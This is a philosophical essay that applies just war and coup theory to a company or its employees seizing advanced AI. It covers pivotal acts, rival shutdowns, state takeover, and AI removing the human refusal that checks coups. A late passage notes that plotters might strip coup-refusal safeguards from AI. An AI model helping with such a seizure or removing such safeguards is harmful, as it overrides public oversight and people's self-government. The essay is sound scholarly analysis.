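# Just War Conditions Applied to the Seizure of AI by a Company or Its Staff

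## The five conditions and three kinds of seizure

Just war theory is the part of moral philosophy about when a war is permissible and how the parties may fight it. It lies between pacifism, which rules out every war, and realism, here the view that morality does not apply once the fighting starts. The part about resorting to force, called *jus ad bellum*, is a short list of conditions that theologians and philosophers drew up for princes and later applied to states.

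People who work on AI safety face a similar question about whether a company that builds advanced AI, or some of its staff, may take control if they believe that doing so could avert a coming catastrophe. A *seizure* here means taking control of advanced AI, or using it to take control, without legal right and against those who hold that right. Few seizures would look like a war, but all would involve coercion by people who claim they must act to prevent a greater evil. The conditions of jus ad bellum are meant to test such claims.

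### The five conditions

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave the list its classical form. His *Summa Theologiae*, in the part New Advent publishes in English as *Question 40. War*, names three requirements: the authority of a sovereign, a just cause and a rightful intention. Francisco Suárez, a sixteenth-century Jesuit quoted in the Acton Institute's *Suarez on just war*, lists just methods instead of right intention, meaning fairness in beginning, fighting and winning a war. Modern lists, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, add proportionality, last resort and a reasonable prospect of success to Aquinas's three. Right intention has faded from the debate, which leaves five conditions. Lazar (2017), in *Just War Theory*, thinks right intention suited an age when princes went to war and the theory's main task was to guide their confessors.

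*Just cause* requires that force aim to prevent or correct a certain kind of wrong. Aquinas held that those attacked must deserve it "on account of some fault". Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian of the generation before Suárez, recognised harm already inflicted as the "sole and only just cause", as quoted by the Hoover Institution. A country that repels an invasion meets the condition, but one that attacks its neighbour over an insult to its flag does not.

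*Right authority*, or legitimate authority, requires that the decision to use force be made by an agent entitled to make it. Aquinas gave two reasons why a private person may not declare war: he can take his grievance to "the tribunal of his superior", and it is not his business to call the people together, as war requires. According to *Just war and the question of authority* (Braun, 2018), many armed men in medieval Europe claimed the right to use force, and church lawyers wanted to reduce the number who did. The lawyers did not restrict self-defence. Pope Innocent IV allowed anyone to fight back on the spot, and called this defence, not war. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Just War Theory* gives the modern example of French resistance to the puppet government at Vichy after 1940. Anyone who thinks that subjects owe the state almost absolute allegiance must condemn the resisters,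 while those who think that a corrupt and unaccountable regime has no sovereignty can grant them the right to fight.

*Proportionality* requires that the good the force achieves outweigh the harm it does, when each is given its proper moral weight. Shelling a port to recover a stolen fishing boat would fail this condition. Aquinas does not list it, though Vitoria taught that a slight wrong does not justify war.

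*Last resort*, or necessity, requires that no less harmful option would serve the aim well enough. This too is missing from Aquinas's three conditions, but an early form of it appears in his remark about the tribunal, since someone who can go to court has no need to fight. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, killing an attacker who threatens one's life would be proportionate, but if knocking her out would stop her just as well, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

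*A reasonable chance of success* requires that the force be likely enough to achieve its aim. Suárez rejected a stricter version, which required a ruler to be morally certain of victory before he attacked, partly because it would never allow a weak state to go to war with a strong one. Even the weaker condition conflicts with common judgments about some cases. Few people call the Dutch resistance to the German occupation unjust, though it had little hope of success without an Allied invasion that for years seemed a fantasy.

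### Traditional theorists and reductivists

Philosophers agree more about the wording of these conditions than about what a war is. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the main statement of the traditional position. It holds that only states may go to war, and that they may do so to defend themselves or other states, or to stop the gravest atrocities. States may do this because they protect their citizens' lives and liberty and the common life those citizens have built over generations. Walzer also thinks that war makes individuals part of collectives. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers whatever either side is fighting for, because nobody can determine each person's guilt on a battlefield. In his view, ordinary morality has to adapt to these circumstances, and the result is a morality particular to war.

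Reductivists deny that war has a morality of its own. McMahan, in *Individual Liability in War*, takes war to be "morally continuous with lesser forms of violent conflict", so the principles that govern individual self-defence and the defence of others also govern war. On this view, war differs only in making the facts harder to establish. What matters is therefore whether a person is liable, meaning that they have lost their right against a particular harm through their own conduct. People become liable by being responsible for a wrongful threat, whether or not they wear a uniform. Cécile Fabre reaches a similar view from cosmopolitanism, which holds that individuals are the basic units of moral concern and that states have rights only so far as those rights serve individuals. She concludes that individuals can wage war "in a private capacity", a phrase quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical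 Reviews' *Cosmopolitan War*.

The two camps are less tidy than this suggests. Some reductivists defend traditional conclusions, and some critics of the tradition are not reductivists.

How much right authority matters depends on whether war is individual defence on a larger scale or an act of a political community. A passer-by who stops a murder needs nobody's permission and doesn't have to represent anyone. If war is the same kind of act, a group that stops a mass murder needs no permission either, and the authority condition is unnecessary. Uwe Steinhoff, a philosopher whom Braun quotes at length, fully accepts this. He writes that "every single individual is a legitimate authority", provided that the person decides responsibly and weighs the relevant facts and moral considerations carefully. If war is instead something that a political community does, somebody must hold the right to act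 for that community, and who that is becomes a central question. Parry (2017) observes that Augustine and Aquinas gave authority "pride of place".

The positions between these two are the most useful for thinking about seizures. Parry looks for a qualified defence of authority that a reductivist could accept. Lazar agrees with the reductivists where life and liberty are at stake, since people who defend those authorise themselves. But many wars also serve political interests, above all the interest in having a government of one's own, and a group that fights for other people's self-government without asking them damages that self-government. A company that seized AI to save humanity would be defending lives, but it would also be deciding a great deal about how everyone lives afterwards, on behalf of people who never appointed it.

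Reductivism also has difficulty with bloodless aggression. David Rodin imagined an invader who will take a country without killing anybody, so long as nobody resists. If the right of national defence were only the sum of the citizens' rights to security, they would have no right to resist him, but most people think they do. Some revisionists, including Helen Frowe, reply that political interests too slight for one person to kill over can justify a war when enough people share them. A seizure of AI might also be bloodless. The complaint against it would then rest largely on political interests, which are the hardest interests to weigh under a theory based on individual self-defence.

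### A checklist or a balance

On the canonical view, a war must meet every condition to be just, and meeting them all is sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, treats a reasonable chance of success as necessary but never sufficient on its own.

One reading of Aquinas gives right authority a still stronger role. *Late scholastic just war theory* describes Vitoria, Suárez and their contemporaries as modelling war on a court, where only a judge may pass sentence. James Turner Johnson, a historian of the tradition, infers that authority comes logically before the other conditions, because only the sovereign may decide whether a cause is just. Braun applies the point to Osama bin Laden, who believed he was in the right when he ordered the attacks of 11 September 2001. On Braun's reading of Aquinas, the question of whether bin Laden had a just cause does not arise, because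 he was a private individual. The Aquinas scholar Gregory Reichberg, however, denies that Aquinas made authority a formal precondition of just cause.

Lazar rejects the checklist. He argues that only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, because a war that failed all the other conditions might still be the least awful option, and it would then satisfy both. The other conditions help determine whether those two are met. If a war lacks a just cause, the people it kills are less likely to be liable to that harm, which makes killing them very hard to justify. If it lacks a reasonable chance of success, the harm is probably pointless, though even a very small chance may suffice if defeat would be terrible enough. Fighters who lack authority commit an additional wrong, because they use the community's name and resources and expose it to dangers it did not choose. They also lose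 the right to appeal to some reasons that would otherwise have counted in their favour.

Proportionality compares the use of force with doing nothing, and last resort compares it with every other option. Because nobody knows the results in advance, both comparisons use expected harm: the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and the products added together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a massacre will kill 100,000 people unless somebody prevents it. An armed intervention would kill 10,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of preventing the massacre. Sanctions would kill 500 through hardship and have a 70 per cent chance. The expected deaths are

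- intervention: 10,000 + 0.2 × 100,000 = 30,000
- sanctions: 500 + 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,500
- doing nothing: 100,000

Intervention is easily proportionate, and if every death counts equally, it also passes the test of last resort, by 500 lives. But few philosophers count deaths equally, and many give more weight to the deaths that an agent causes than to those it fails to prevent. If each death the agent causes counts just 6 per cent more, sanctions are the better option and the intervention is wrong.

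The example also shows how much the conclusion depends on the estimates. An intervener who put the chance of success at 90 per cent instead of 80 would conclude that sanctions were not even close. Lazar warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people almost always overrate what military means will achieve and overlook the side effects, so he would keep strict legal limits on preventive war. Braun similarly objects to dropping the authority condition because people can misjudge whether their own cause is just, and allowing more of them to act on that judgement will mean more violence.

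The choice between the two views matters a great deal for a seizure. On the checklist view, a company without right authority acts wrongly, however grave the danger. On Lazar's view, its lack of authority counts heavily against acting, but a grave enough danger could in principle outweigh that, and the company or a handful of its employees would judge whether it did. Lazar's view seems the better account of what makes force permissible, but it is a poor rule for people who have already half decided to act.

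### The pivotal act

In AI safety, the idea that a private group might seize control for everybody's good grew out of the notion of a *pivotal act*. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He defined it as an act that would make a large positive difference to the world a billion years later. In most discussions it refers more narrowly to a single action, usually imagined as done with advanced AI, that ends the danger from other AI projects.

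The argument for a pivotal act is that once one developer can build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, others will soon be able to do the same. The first developer's caution won't make the others cautious, and governments may fail to restrain them in time. If the first developer can control its own system, it therefore has a brief period in which it could stop all the others, and perhaps should. The usual example is destroying the specialised chips that rival systems run on, which is meant to show how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a workable plan.

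A pivotal act need not be a seizure, since governments could in principle carry one out together and lawfully. Those who favour a unilateral act mostly do so because they think governments will not manage a joint one, and some of them claim only that a well-meaning team that happens to have such a system should use it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has objected that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts on it.

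### Three standard cases

In a *staff seizure*, insiders take exclusive control of their company's most capable system. They coerce the board and the executives, who have the right to direct it, and through them the shareholders. Colleagues and customers bear some of the risk, but outsiders bear most of it, and they depend on the judgement of a few people they have never heard of and cannot remove. The insiders break their contracts and their duties to their employer, and very probably the laws on property and computer misuse. Their case looks strongest when they believe the company's leaders are about to cause the catastrophe.

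In a *rival shutdown*, the case closest to the pivotal act, a company uses its AI to disable other developers' projects. The company may have every right to run its own system, but that gives it no right over its competitors' work. It coerces those competitors and any government that owns or protects their projects. It endangers third parties who rely on the same computers or networks, as well as its fellow citizens if a foreign state retaliates against the whole country. It also breaks criminal laws against damaging property and computers, probably in several countries. If it disables a foreign state's project, it does what, in the traditional view, even its own government could do only for one of a very few causes.

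In a *state takeover*, a group uses AI to take over the powers of government. It coerces officials first and then the entire population, who lose their say in who rules them and bear the risks, including civil war if the attempt only partly succeeds. The group breaks the constitution and any laws against treason or insurrection. Theories of coups and revolutions address such acts more directly than just war theory does.

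One kind of seizure can turn into another. Disabled projects can start again, so a single rival shutdown might delay them only briefly, and governments would probably treat the company responsible as an enemy. Critics of the pivotal act have argued that to make the result last, the company would have to overpower or absorb those governments, which is a state takeover. Defenders answer that some acts might not provoke governments at all. Anyone who plans a rival shutdown needs a reason to believe that answer, because otherwise they have to weigh the harm of a state takeover.

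Resigning, refusing to work on a system and reporting a danger are not seizures. An engineer who resigns or refuses withholds her labour, which she has a right to do, and even a mass walkout that halts a project leaves the system with its owners. An engineer who reports a danger to a regulator or a court does what Aquinas thought an aggrieved private person should do. She may break a confidentiality agreement, and in some places the law, but other people still decide what happens to the system. If she locks the owners out of the system so that they cannot ignore her warning, she has begun a staff seizure.

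## From wars to coups: how the conditions carry over

A seizure of AI is more like a coup than a war. In a coup, a small group inside an institution uses its position to take control quickly and illegally, and most of the people affected find out afterwards. Wars between states are a poor model even for most modern fighting. Jonathan Parry's *Civil War and Revolution* cites a count of 118 armed conflicts between 1989 and 2004, only seven of them between states. A few philosophers have therefore asked what just war conditions would require of rebels and of officers who overthrow a government.

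### Finlay on just and unjust coups

The political theorist Christopher Finlay (2017) took up the question in *Just and Unjust Coups d'état?*, just after Zimbabwe's army had ended Robert Mugabe's presidency. A man in fatigues had announced on national television that the army was in control, but denied that this was a coup. Finlay thinks the denial reflects a habit of calling a takeover a coup only when one condemns it. People are more likely to use the word for the overthrow of Egypt's elected president Mohamed Morsi in 2013 than for the fall of Hosni Mubarak in 2011, although the army decided the outcome in both cases after mass protests.

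He lists six usual features of a coup and finds that people accept each of them, at least sometimes, in another setting:

- *Coercion.* Police officers and armies in just wars also threaten force.
- *Abrupt political change.* Revolutionaries aim at it, and many people admire them for it if the regime is oppressive enough.
- *Illegality.* Revolutions break the law too.
- *Insubordination.* Soldiers may deserve praise for refusing to put down dissent by force. John Hyten, an American air force general, said he would refuse an illegal presidential order to launch a nuclear weapon.
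- *Military rule.* After a war, an army may have to govern for a while because no civilian institution can protect people.
- *Lack of popular support.* Some coups have plenty of support, and many Zimbabweans celebrated Mugabe's fall.

A staff seizure would have most of these features, and on this argument none of them is enough to condemn it. Finlay is troubled, however, that in many coups soldiers take political decisions away from civilians. Technical experts would do the same in a seizure of AI.

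Finlay's conditions for a justified coup start from a right to resist oppression. People hold this right first against their own government. If the government fails them, they may claim help from rebels or foreign states, and he sees no reason in principle why they could not also claim it from generals able to help. A coup has a just cause if it reduces oppression or stops it from growing. The belief that the generals would govern somewhat better is not enough.

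A coup's chance of success must be high enough to outweigh the chance of making things worse. Order may collapse, or the new rulers may find that they cannot give up power. A failed coup may also strengthen the government it was meant to remove, as happened in Turkey in 2016, when President Erdoğan used the attempt to justify a much harsher crackdown. Because of these risks, Finlay wants a strict test of last resort. He also requires that the harm to bystanders be proportionate to the benefits.

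Finlay treats right intention as crucial, although it is not one of the five conditions. He thinks any suspicion of ulterior motives is a compelling reason to call off the coup. Few companies could pass that test when shutting down rivals, because they would be putting competitors out of business, whatever their directors sincerely believed.

Other work on "just coups" divides the subject as just war theory does, into *jus ad coup* (the decision to act), *jus in coup* (conduct during the coup) and *jus post coup* (what follows). Its most persuasive example is the overthrow of a collapsing, genocidal dictatorship. The legal scholar Ozan Varol goes further in *The Democratic Coup d'Etat* (2012), disputing the assumption that every military coup is an attack on democracy. He drew partly on fieldwork in Egypt and Turkey in 2011. Egypt's later history supports his argument less well. The army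 overthrew President Morsi in 2013, and its commander resigned in 2014 to run for president and won.

Finlay puts special weight on what happens after a coup, because a coup that suspends civilian rule may end up abolishing it. He requires a clear plan for taking the army out of politics and for supporting a new political order that respects human rights and democratic principles. A group that carried out a state takeover could in principle meet this demand by restoring elections. The demand is harder to apply to the other two standard cases. Insiders who take a system away from executives they consider reckless can hardly plan to return it to the same executives. They would have to name another recipient, such as a regulator, that was willing and able to look after the system.

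If a company takes power to shut down rival AI projects, giving that power back could let them start again, which conflicts with its reason for taking power. If the company stops them from restarting, it has put itself permanently in charge of who may develop AI.

### The cure and the disease

Finlay can imagine a coup that meets his conditions, such as the plot of 20 July 1944 against Hitler, though he adds that military and civilian power were by then hard to tell apart in Germany. His deeper worry is about who leads coups. Foreign armies that intervene against an oppressor usually answer to civilian politicians, and some revolutionary movements keep their fighters under political leaders, but in a military coup the officers are in charge.

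Finlay connects this with *domination*, being subject to a power that does not have to take one's interests or preferences into account. People can be dominated even when nobody is starving them or shooting at them. He argues that officers are badly placed to end domination because their profession works by force. They are likely to use force on people whose politics do not fit their plans as well as on people who take up arms.

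Armies are also often part of the evil that a coup is supposed to remove, so the cure is typically, in Finlay's phrase, "itself an offshoot of the disease". If a regime oppresses people violently, it probably uses the army to do so. If the regime is corrupt, the plotters may be hoping for a share of the proceeds, since corrupt states offer the richest rewards to whoever captures them. If the complaint is authoritarian rule, the army is traditionally the most authoritarian institution in the country.

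Much of this applies to AI developers. If the danger is that companies are racing to build systems they cannot control, a company at the front of the race has done more than most to create that danger. Shutting down its rivals would end every dangerous project except its own and give it a monopoly. The public would have no more say over the company than Zimbabweans had over their generals. Even if the company prevented a catastrophe, people would live under domination in Finlay's sense.

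The argument about the military profession applies less well to a software company, because engineers do not spend their careers learning to use force. Their profession may instead bias them toward expecting technical solutions to political problems. Staff can also be less complicit than their employer, as when a researcher has warned her managers for years, although her work may also have helped make the system powerful.

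A defender of seizure could reply that complicity is a reason to act. Someone who starts a fire has a stronger duty than a passer-by to help put it out, and a company that helped to start the race might have a special duty to end it. But the company can begin to meet that duty by halting its own project, which needs nobody's permission. Its share of the blame does not give it any right over other people's work.

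The objection therefore gives outsiders a reason to distrust developers who seize an AI system, but it does not prove that every such seizure would be wrong. The distrust is hard to dispel because the same facts that enable people to carry out a seizure also make them suspect. A general can overthrow a government because it gave him troops, and insiders can take over an AI system because they were trusted to build or run it. Finlay wants his conditions to help the public judge the claims of soldiers who seize power, and he explicitly does not offer them as advice to plotters. He left open whether the takeover in Zimbabwe was justified. It looked more promising than many earlier African coups, but the army had arrested opponents of Emmerson Mnangagwa, who then became president.

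### Piłsudski's coup as a citizen's arrest

Another way to justify a coup is to treat it as emergency law enforcement. In May 1926 Marshal Józef Piłsudski used troops to force out Poland's elected government. He declined the presidency and did not set up a conventional dictatorship, but he remained the power behind the government until his death. One philosophical defence of the May Coup compares it to a citizen's arrest. A private person may sometimes restrain a wrongdoer when no police officer can, and on this reading Piłsudski arrested a government that had failed the nation. The defence rests on the just war idea of legitimate authority and on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. It concerns whether he had a just cause, not whether the coup achieved its purpose.

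The comparison with a citizen's arrest is attractive because it shows how someone without the relevant office could have narrow, temporary authority. It also implies limits, such as using little force, and Piłsudski went far beyond them. *Warszawa 1926* (Knyt and Chojnowski, 2006) reports that the three days of the coup left 215 soldiers and 164 civilians dead and about 900 people wounded.

An arrest should also end with the suspect in the hands of the police or a court. Piłsudski took power himself instead of handing the people he overthrew to either. *Polska racja stanu i legalizacja przez Józefa Piłsudskiego przewrotu majowego 1926* (Gaul, 2019) describes how he lacked a legal framework for his rule and campaigned for legitimacy afterwards. *From May to Bereza* (Kowalski, 2020) finds "legal nihilism" in the conduct of his political camp between 1926 and 1935. Olstowski considers the government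 of Piłsudski's supporters authoritarian, though different from its European counterparts in origin and character.

The intention to hand a suspect over is part of what distinguishes an arrest from a kidnapping, even if these consequences are beside the point, as a defender could argue. Observers can ask about that intention on the first day, before they know any of the consequences.

A staff seizure would be comparable to a citizen's arrest only if it were very limited. The insiders could do no more than stop the system from causing harm, and they would have to hand it to a lawful authority as soon as one would take it. A pivotal act would not qualify, because its purpose is to settle the matter permanently.

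### From interstate war to revolution

The conditions might still fail to carry over if they depend on something that only states have. Reductivists, who deny that war has moral rules of its own, don't face this problem because they think anyone may justify harm as defence or, when the victims are bystanders, as the lesser evil. Parry calls the opposing view exceptionalism. Exceptionalists have to say which property of war makes the difference. Their candidates include membership in a morally important group, a leader's authority to give binding orders, an agreement between the two sides, and conventions that limit suffering.

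Parry doubts that these properties are common in irregular conflicts. He also points out that exceptionalists must draw a clear line between war and large-scale banditry, which is not easy. AI companies meet these standards even less well than most rebel groups. An employment contract does not create a political community or give a manager authority to order harm to outsiders. No agreement among developers permits one of them to disable another. It is also hard to see why people choosing a convention to reduce suffering would choose one that let companies seize power.

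The restrictions of just war theory carry over to the seizure of AI much better than its permissions do. A group that seizes AI cannot claim the special permissions that Walzer and others grant to soldiers, so it has to justify each harm by the ordinary standards of defence and lesser evil.

Allen Buchanan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Revolution*, warns that the conditions need substantial changes even to carry over from wars between states to revolutions. He finds seven differences between the two. Revolutionaries claim to act for the people, usually without any institution through which the people could have authorised them. Several groups may make this claim and fight one another for the leadership. They have no standing army, so they must recruit, although each potential recruit can see that joining is dangerous and will hardly change the outcome. They may agree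 that the regime must fall but disagree violently about what should replace it. If they win, they may be unable to keep order. Foreign powers tend to support opposite sides, which prolongs the fighting. Finally, a tyranny's propaganda may prevent people from seeing how badly it governs.

For a seizure of AI, some of these difficulties would be worse and others would shrink or disappear:

| Difficulty in a revolution | Staff seizure | Rival shutdown | State takeover |
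|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation by the people | Worse where lawful channels are open | Worse, as it affects people in many countries | Worse if voters chose the government |
| Rival claims to leadership | Weaker while one group has sole control | Worse, as every developer can make the same claim | Weaker if no other group has comparable AI |
| Recruiting supporters | Almost vanishes | Almost vanishes | Vanishes if AI can replace supporters |
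| No agreement on what comes next | Remains | Weaker at first, then returns | Remains |
| Anarchy | Mostly vanishes, as the government survives | Weaker, unless states retaliate | Remains, especially after a partial success |
| Foreign intervention | Usually weaker | Worse if a foreign state owns or protects a project | Remains |
| Propaganda hides the wrong | Weaker, though companies keep secrets | Weaker in a free society | Depends on the regime |

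Revolutionaries who lack authorisation often have an excuse, because the regime prevents anyone from giving it. Buchanan therefore allows for unauthorised action where nobody can obtain authority. A company in a working democracy would find it harder to use this excuse, because it can warn legislators and the press, even if they respond slowly.

Rival claims are a particular problem for a rival shutdown. Every developer that considers itself careful, which is probably all of them, can argue that a careful developer should stop the reckless ones. If two companies act on this argument at once, each becomes the threat that the other is trying to stop.

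Buchanan's discussion of propaganda concerns populations whose rulers control the schools and the media. People in a free country who doubt that an AI catastrophe is coming have heard experts disagree about it. Even if they underestimate AI, their doubt is no sign that anyone has manipulated them. Secrecy inside a company is a closer parallel, but an employee can address it by disclosing what she knows.

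Buchanan also notes that what counts as violence is disputed, because rebels who disable a power grid may kill people without firing a shot. Shutting down a rival's systems could likewise kill people if hospitals or utilities depended on them. He separates the decision to start a revolution from the decision to join one that has already begun, which may be justified even if starting it was not. An engineer who discovers that colleagues have already taken control would face the second kind of decision, and she might have good reason to help keep the system safe even if she would have opposed the seizure.

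### The loss of human refusal

A group seizing AI needs to recruit almost no one, which removes a cause of violence but also a check on the group. Buchanan traces some of the worst conduct in revolutions to recruitment. Rebels punish people who stay out, the regime punishes people who join, and both end up terrorising the population they claim to protect. A group that needs no recruits has no reason to punish people for staying out, but it also doesn't have to ask other people for help, so they have no chance to refuse.

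Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Power is therefore spread across society to some degree, regardless of the constitution. Throughout history, people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. Writing about armies in *Collections* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux similarly argues that laws restrain armed people only as far as those people collectively agree to be restrained.

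Sufficiently capable AI could remove this dependence. Forethought argues that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because the new rulers would not need the strikers. The rulers could eventually replace their human allies as well. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise contrasts traditional coups, which need many conspirators, with one that a handful of people could carry out using highly advanced AI.

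The argument assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in the relevant fields, which Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 was well beyond what AI could then do. Where the argument has AI replacing soldiers and officials, it also assumes that institutions already use many such systems. No coup of this kind had taken place, so the report's conclusions about what the technology would make possible could not be tested against real cases. Its account of the existing check on coups is easier to support. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, and Forethought's explanation is that soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

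A calculation with invented figures shows why the number of participants matters. Suppose that a coup needs the help of 20 officers, who decide independently. Each would join a justified coup with a probability of 95 per cent, and an unjustified one with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance that all 20 agree is

- justified coup: 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent
- unjustified coup: 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent

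The justified coup is about 31 times as likely to go ahead as the unjustified one, even though each officer judges only slightly better than chance. If the coup needs only two officers, the justified coup has about a 90 per cent chance of going ahead and the unjustified one about 64 per cent, which makes the justified coup 1.4 times as likely.

Real officers do not decide independently, because they watch one another and many will join whichever side seems likely to win. They may also care more about promotion than about justice, and many bad coups have found enough willing participants. Human refusal is therefore an unreliable moral test. But plotters who need other people's help must explain themselves to people who can say no, some of whom will ask about the cause, the law and the likely casualties. A few colleagues who chose one another because they already agreed would provide almost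 no test.

Governments could lose the same check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how dependence on police and soldiers keeps a government responsive to people. The government cannot antagonise its own forces too much or badly harm the communities they come from, and the forces can refuse orders. Revolution remains a last resort. A state with AI in its security services could become much harder to resist. That possibility might lead someone to seize AI first, but outsiders would have as much reason to fear that person as the state, because neither would depend on people who could refuse orders.

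One remedy, which Forethought recommends, is to set rules under which AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Such systems would need some of the judgement that people expect from a good subordinate. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) doubted that the AI of its time had this judgement, since a subordinate must sometimes question or override an illegal or unethical order, and people often disagree about which orders those are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same question about weapons. Avoiding a worldwide nuclear war required human control and sometimes disobedience, and it is uncertain whether military AI systems could leave room for such disobedience.

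An AI that reliably refused to help with coups would also refuse to help with a well-intentioned seizure. The people planning the seizure would regard this as a defect and might remove the safeguard, which would leave no participant able to refuse them.

Finlay's demand for a plan to give power back is also a weaker safeguard when people can no longer obstruct a regime by refusing to cooperate. Generals who promise elections may keep the promise because their soldiers, officials and taxpayers will not tolerate military rule for ever. A group with an AI workforce might not depend on any of these people. In that case, even if the group sincerely announced an excellent plan, nobody could hold it to that plan if it changed its mind.

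## Just cause: averting a catastrophe that has not yet begun

A group that took such power would need a very strong reason, and it would claim to be defending others. It would argue that a developer is building a system that may kill an enormous number of people who never agreed to the risk. Defending others against a wrongful attack is a standard just cause for using force, and here the others include almost everyone alive.

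The 2023 online post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* compares AI developers to gamblers. People may risk their own lives on a bet that could make them rich, but they may not risk anyone else's. Promising to share the winnings does not make the bet acceptable. If someone drugged a short-sighted stranger in an alley and corrected his eyesight, the stranger would have a complaint even if the operation went perfectly, because he had no chance to refuse.

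One reader objected that the same argument would condemn industrialisation, which also changed everyone's life without their consent. This is a good objection to any argument that relies on consent alone, but factory owners did not run a serious risk of killing everybody. Experts disagree about the size of the risk from AI, though *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent. The just cause for a seizure therefore depends on an estimate of the danger as well as on the lack of consent.

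The post also argues that even a safe and obedient AI would be a kind of aggression, because it would impose its maker's values on everyone else. People planning to seize an AI can hardly make this objection, since they could impose their own values in the same way.

### A threat that is not yet imminent

Force that repels an attack in progress is plain defence. Force against an imminent attack is pre-emptive, and force against a threat that is not yet imminent is preventive. McMahan notes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that international lawyers disagree about pre-emptive force but agree that preventive war is illegal. Almost every seizure of AI would be preventive, because the system that people fear either does not exist yet or has not harmed anyone.

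McMahan finds the moral line between the two less clear. All defence is preventive in one sense, since nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming. That evidence is fallible, because the attacker may be incompetent or relent, and a distant threat can be more certain than an immediate one.

In McMahan's main example, an illness will leave you completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you once you are paralysed, and you find the plan in his diary. He persuades the police that you are deluded, and only one hospital has the equipment to keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if that is the only way to survive. The law normally forbids private people to use preventive force because the police and courts are supposed to make it unnecessary, but here they have failed.

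Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is a real case of the same kind. The reactor was not yet running, and once it was, bombing it would have released radioactive material. An official newspaper in Baghdad had written that the reactor was intended for use against "the Zionist enemy". McMahan thinks the case for the attack is very strong, partly because, on his account, it caused no casualties.

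Supporters of a seizure believe that humanity is in a similar position, and that nobody will be able to stop an AI once it is powerful enough. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise want governments to act before anyone trains such a system. But the patient has a confession and a diary as evidence, and Israel had a published threat. The evidence about AI consists of theoretical arguments and the misbehaviour of weaker systems, and no developer has announced a plan to kill anyone. McMahan's examples show that a distant threat can justify force if the evidence is good enough, but they do not show that the evidence about AI meets that standard.

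Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects merely preventive attacks because the soldiers who die in them may have done nothing threatening. But he allows a state to strike first, even before an attack is imminent, if it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

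Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. In May Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the fighting. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay mobilized for long. He concludes that Israel's attack on 5 June was legitimate.

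A company about to build an extremely powerful AI might meet two parts of Walzer's standard, because its preparations are active and waiting may increase the danger. But it doesn't meet the third, a manifest intent to injure. Walzer also excludes the ordinary preparations of an arms race, unless they break a limit the parties have formally or tacitly agreed on. By his standard, racing to build AI is not aggression, at least until developers or states have agreed on a limit.

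Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane are more willing to allow preventive force, but only within institutions that hold states accountable. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they propose that a state first present its evidence to the United Nations Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. The reviewers would assess whether its claims were accurate and its force proportionate, and an unfavourable finding would bring sanctions. States that had opposed the action would face the same review. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own rules of accountability. Because powerful states might refuse to pay compensation, they could place assets in escrow beforehand.

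Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that waiting improves the evidence but can also make a threat harder to stop. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but Germany had become harder to stop. They also point to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine months later, the United States had arguably shown neither that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction nor that there had been good reason to think so.

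Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubts that such institutions could establish whether a distant threat is real. States that want a war have incentives to get the answer wrong and to withhold what they know, and a committee may reason no better than its members. He also criticises Buchanan for saying little about civilian deaths, which are usually far more certain than the attack a preventive war is supposed to avert.

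A secret seizure could not follow Buchanan and Keohane's procedure. Insiders who put their evidence to an outside body would only be reporting a danger, and would probably lose any chance of surprise. They could promise to accept a review afterwards, but by then they would control the system, and the reviewers might be unable to punish them. The proposal does favour them in one respect, because a government that had dismissed a well-founded warning would also have to answer for its mistake.

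### Liability for imposing a risk

Walzer's standard requires an intent to injure, which suits armies because they are dangerous mainly when somebody means to use them. An AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. If its developers don't intend to injure anyone, the case for coercing them has to rest on the risk they knowingly create, and on whether creating it makes them liable.

A high probability of future harm is not enough for liability. McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy with genes that make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. It may be permissible to lock the boy up if nothing milder would protect people, but doing so would still be unjust to him because he has done nothing to lose his rights. Society would owe him compensation.

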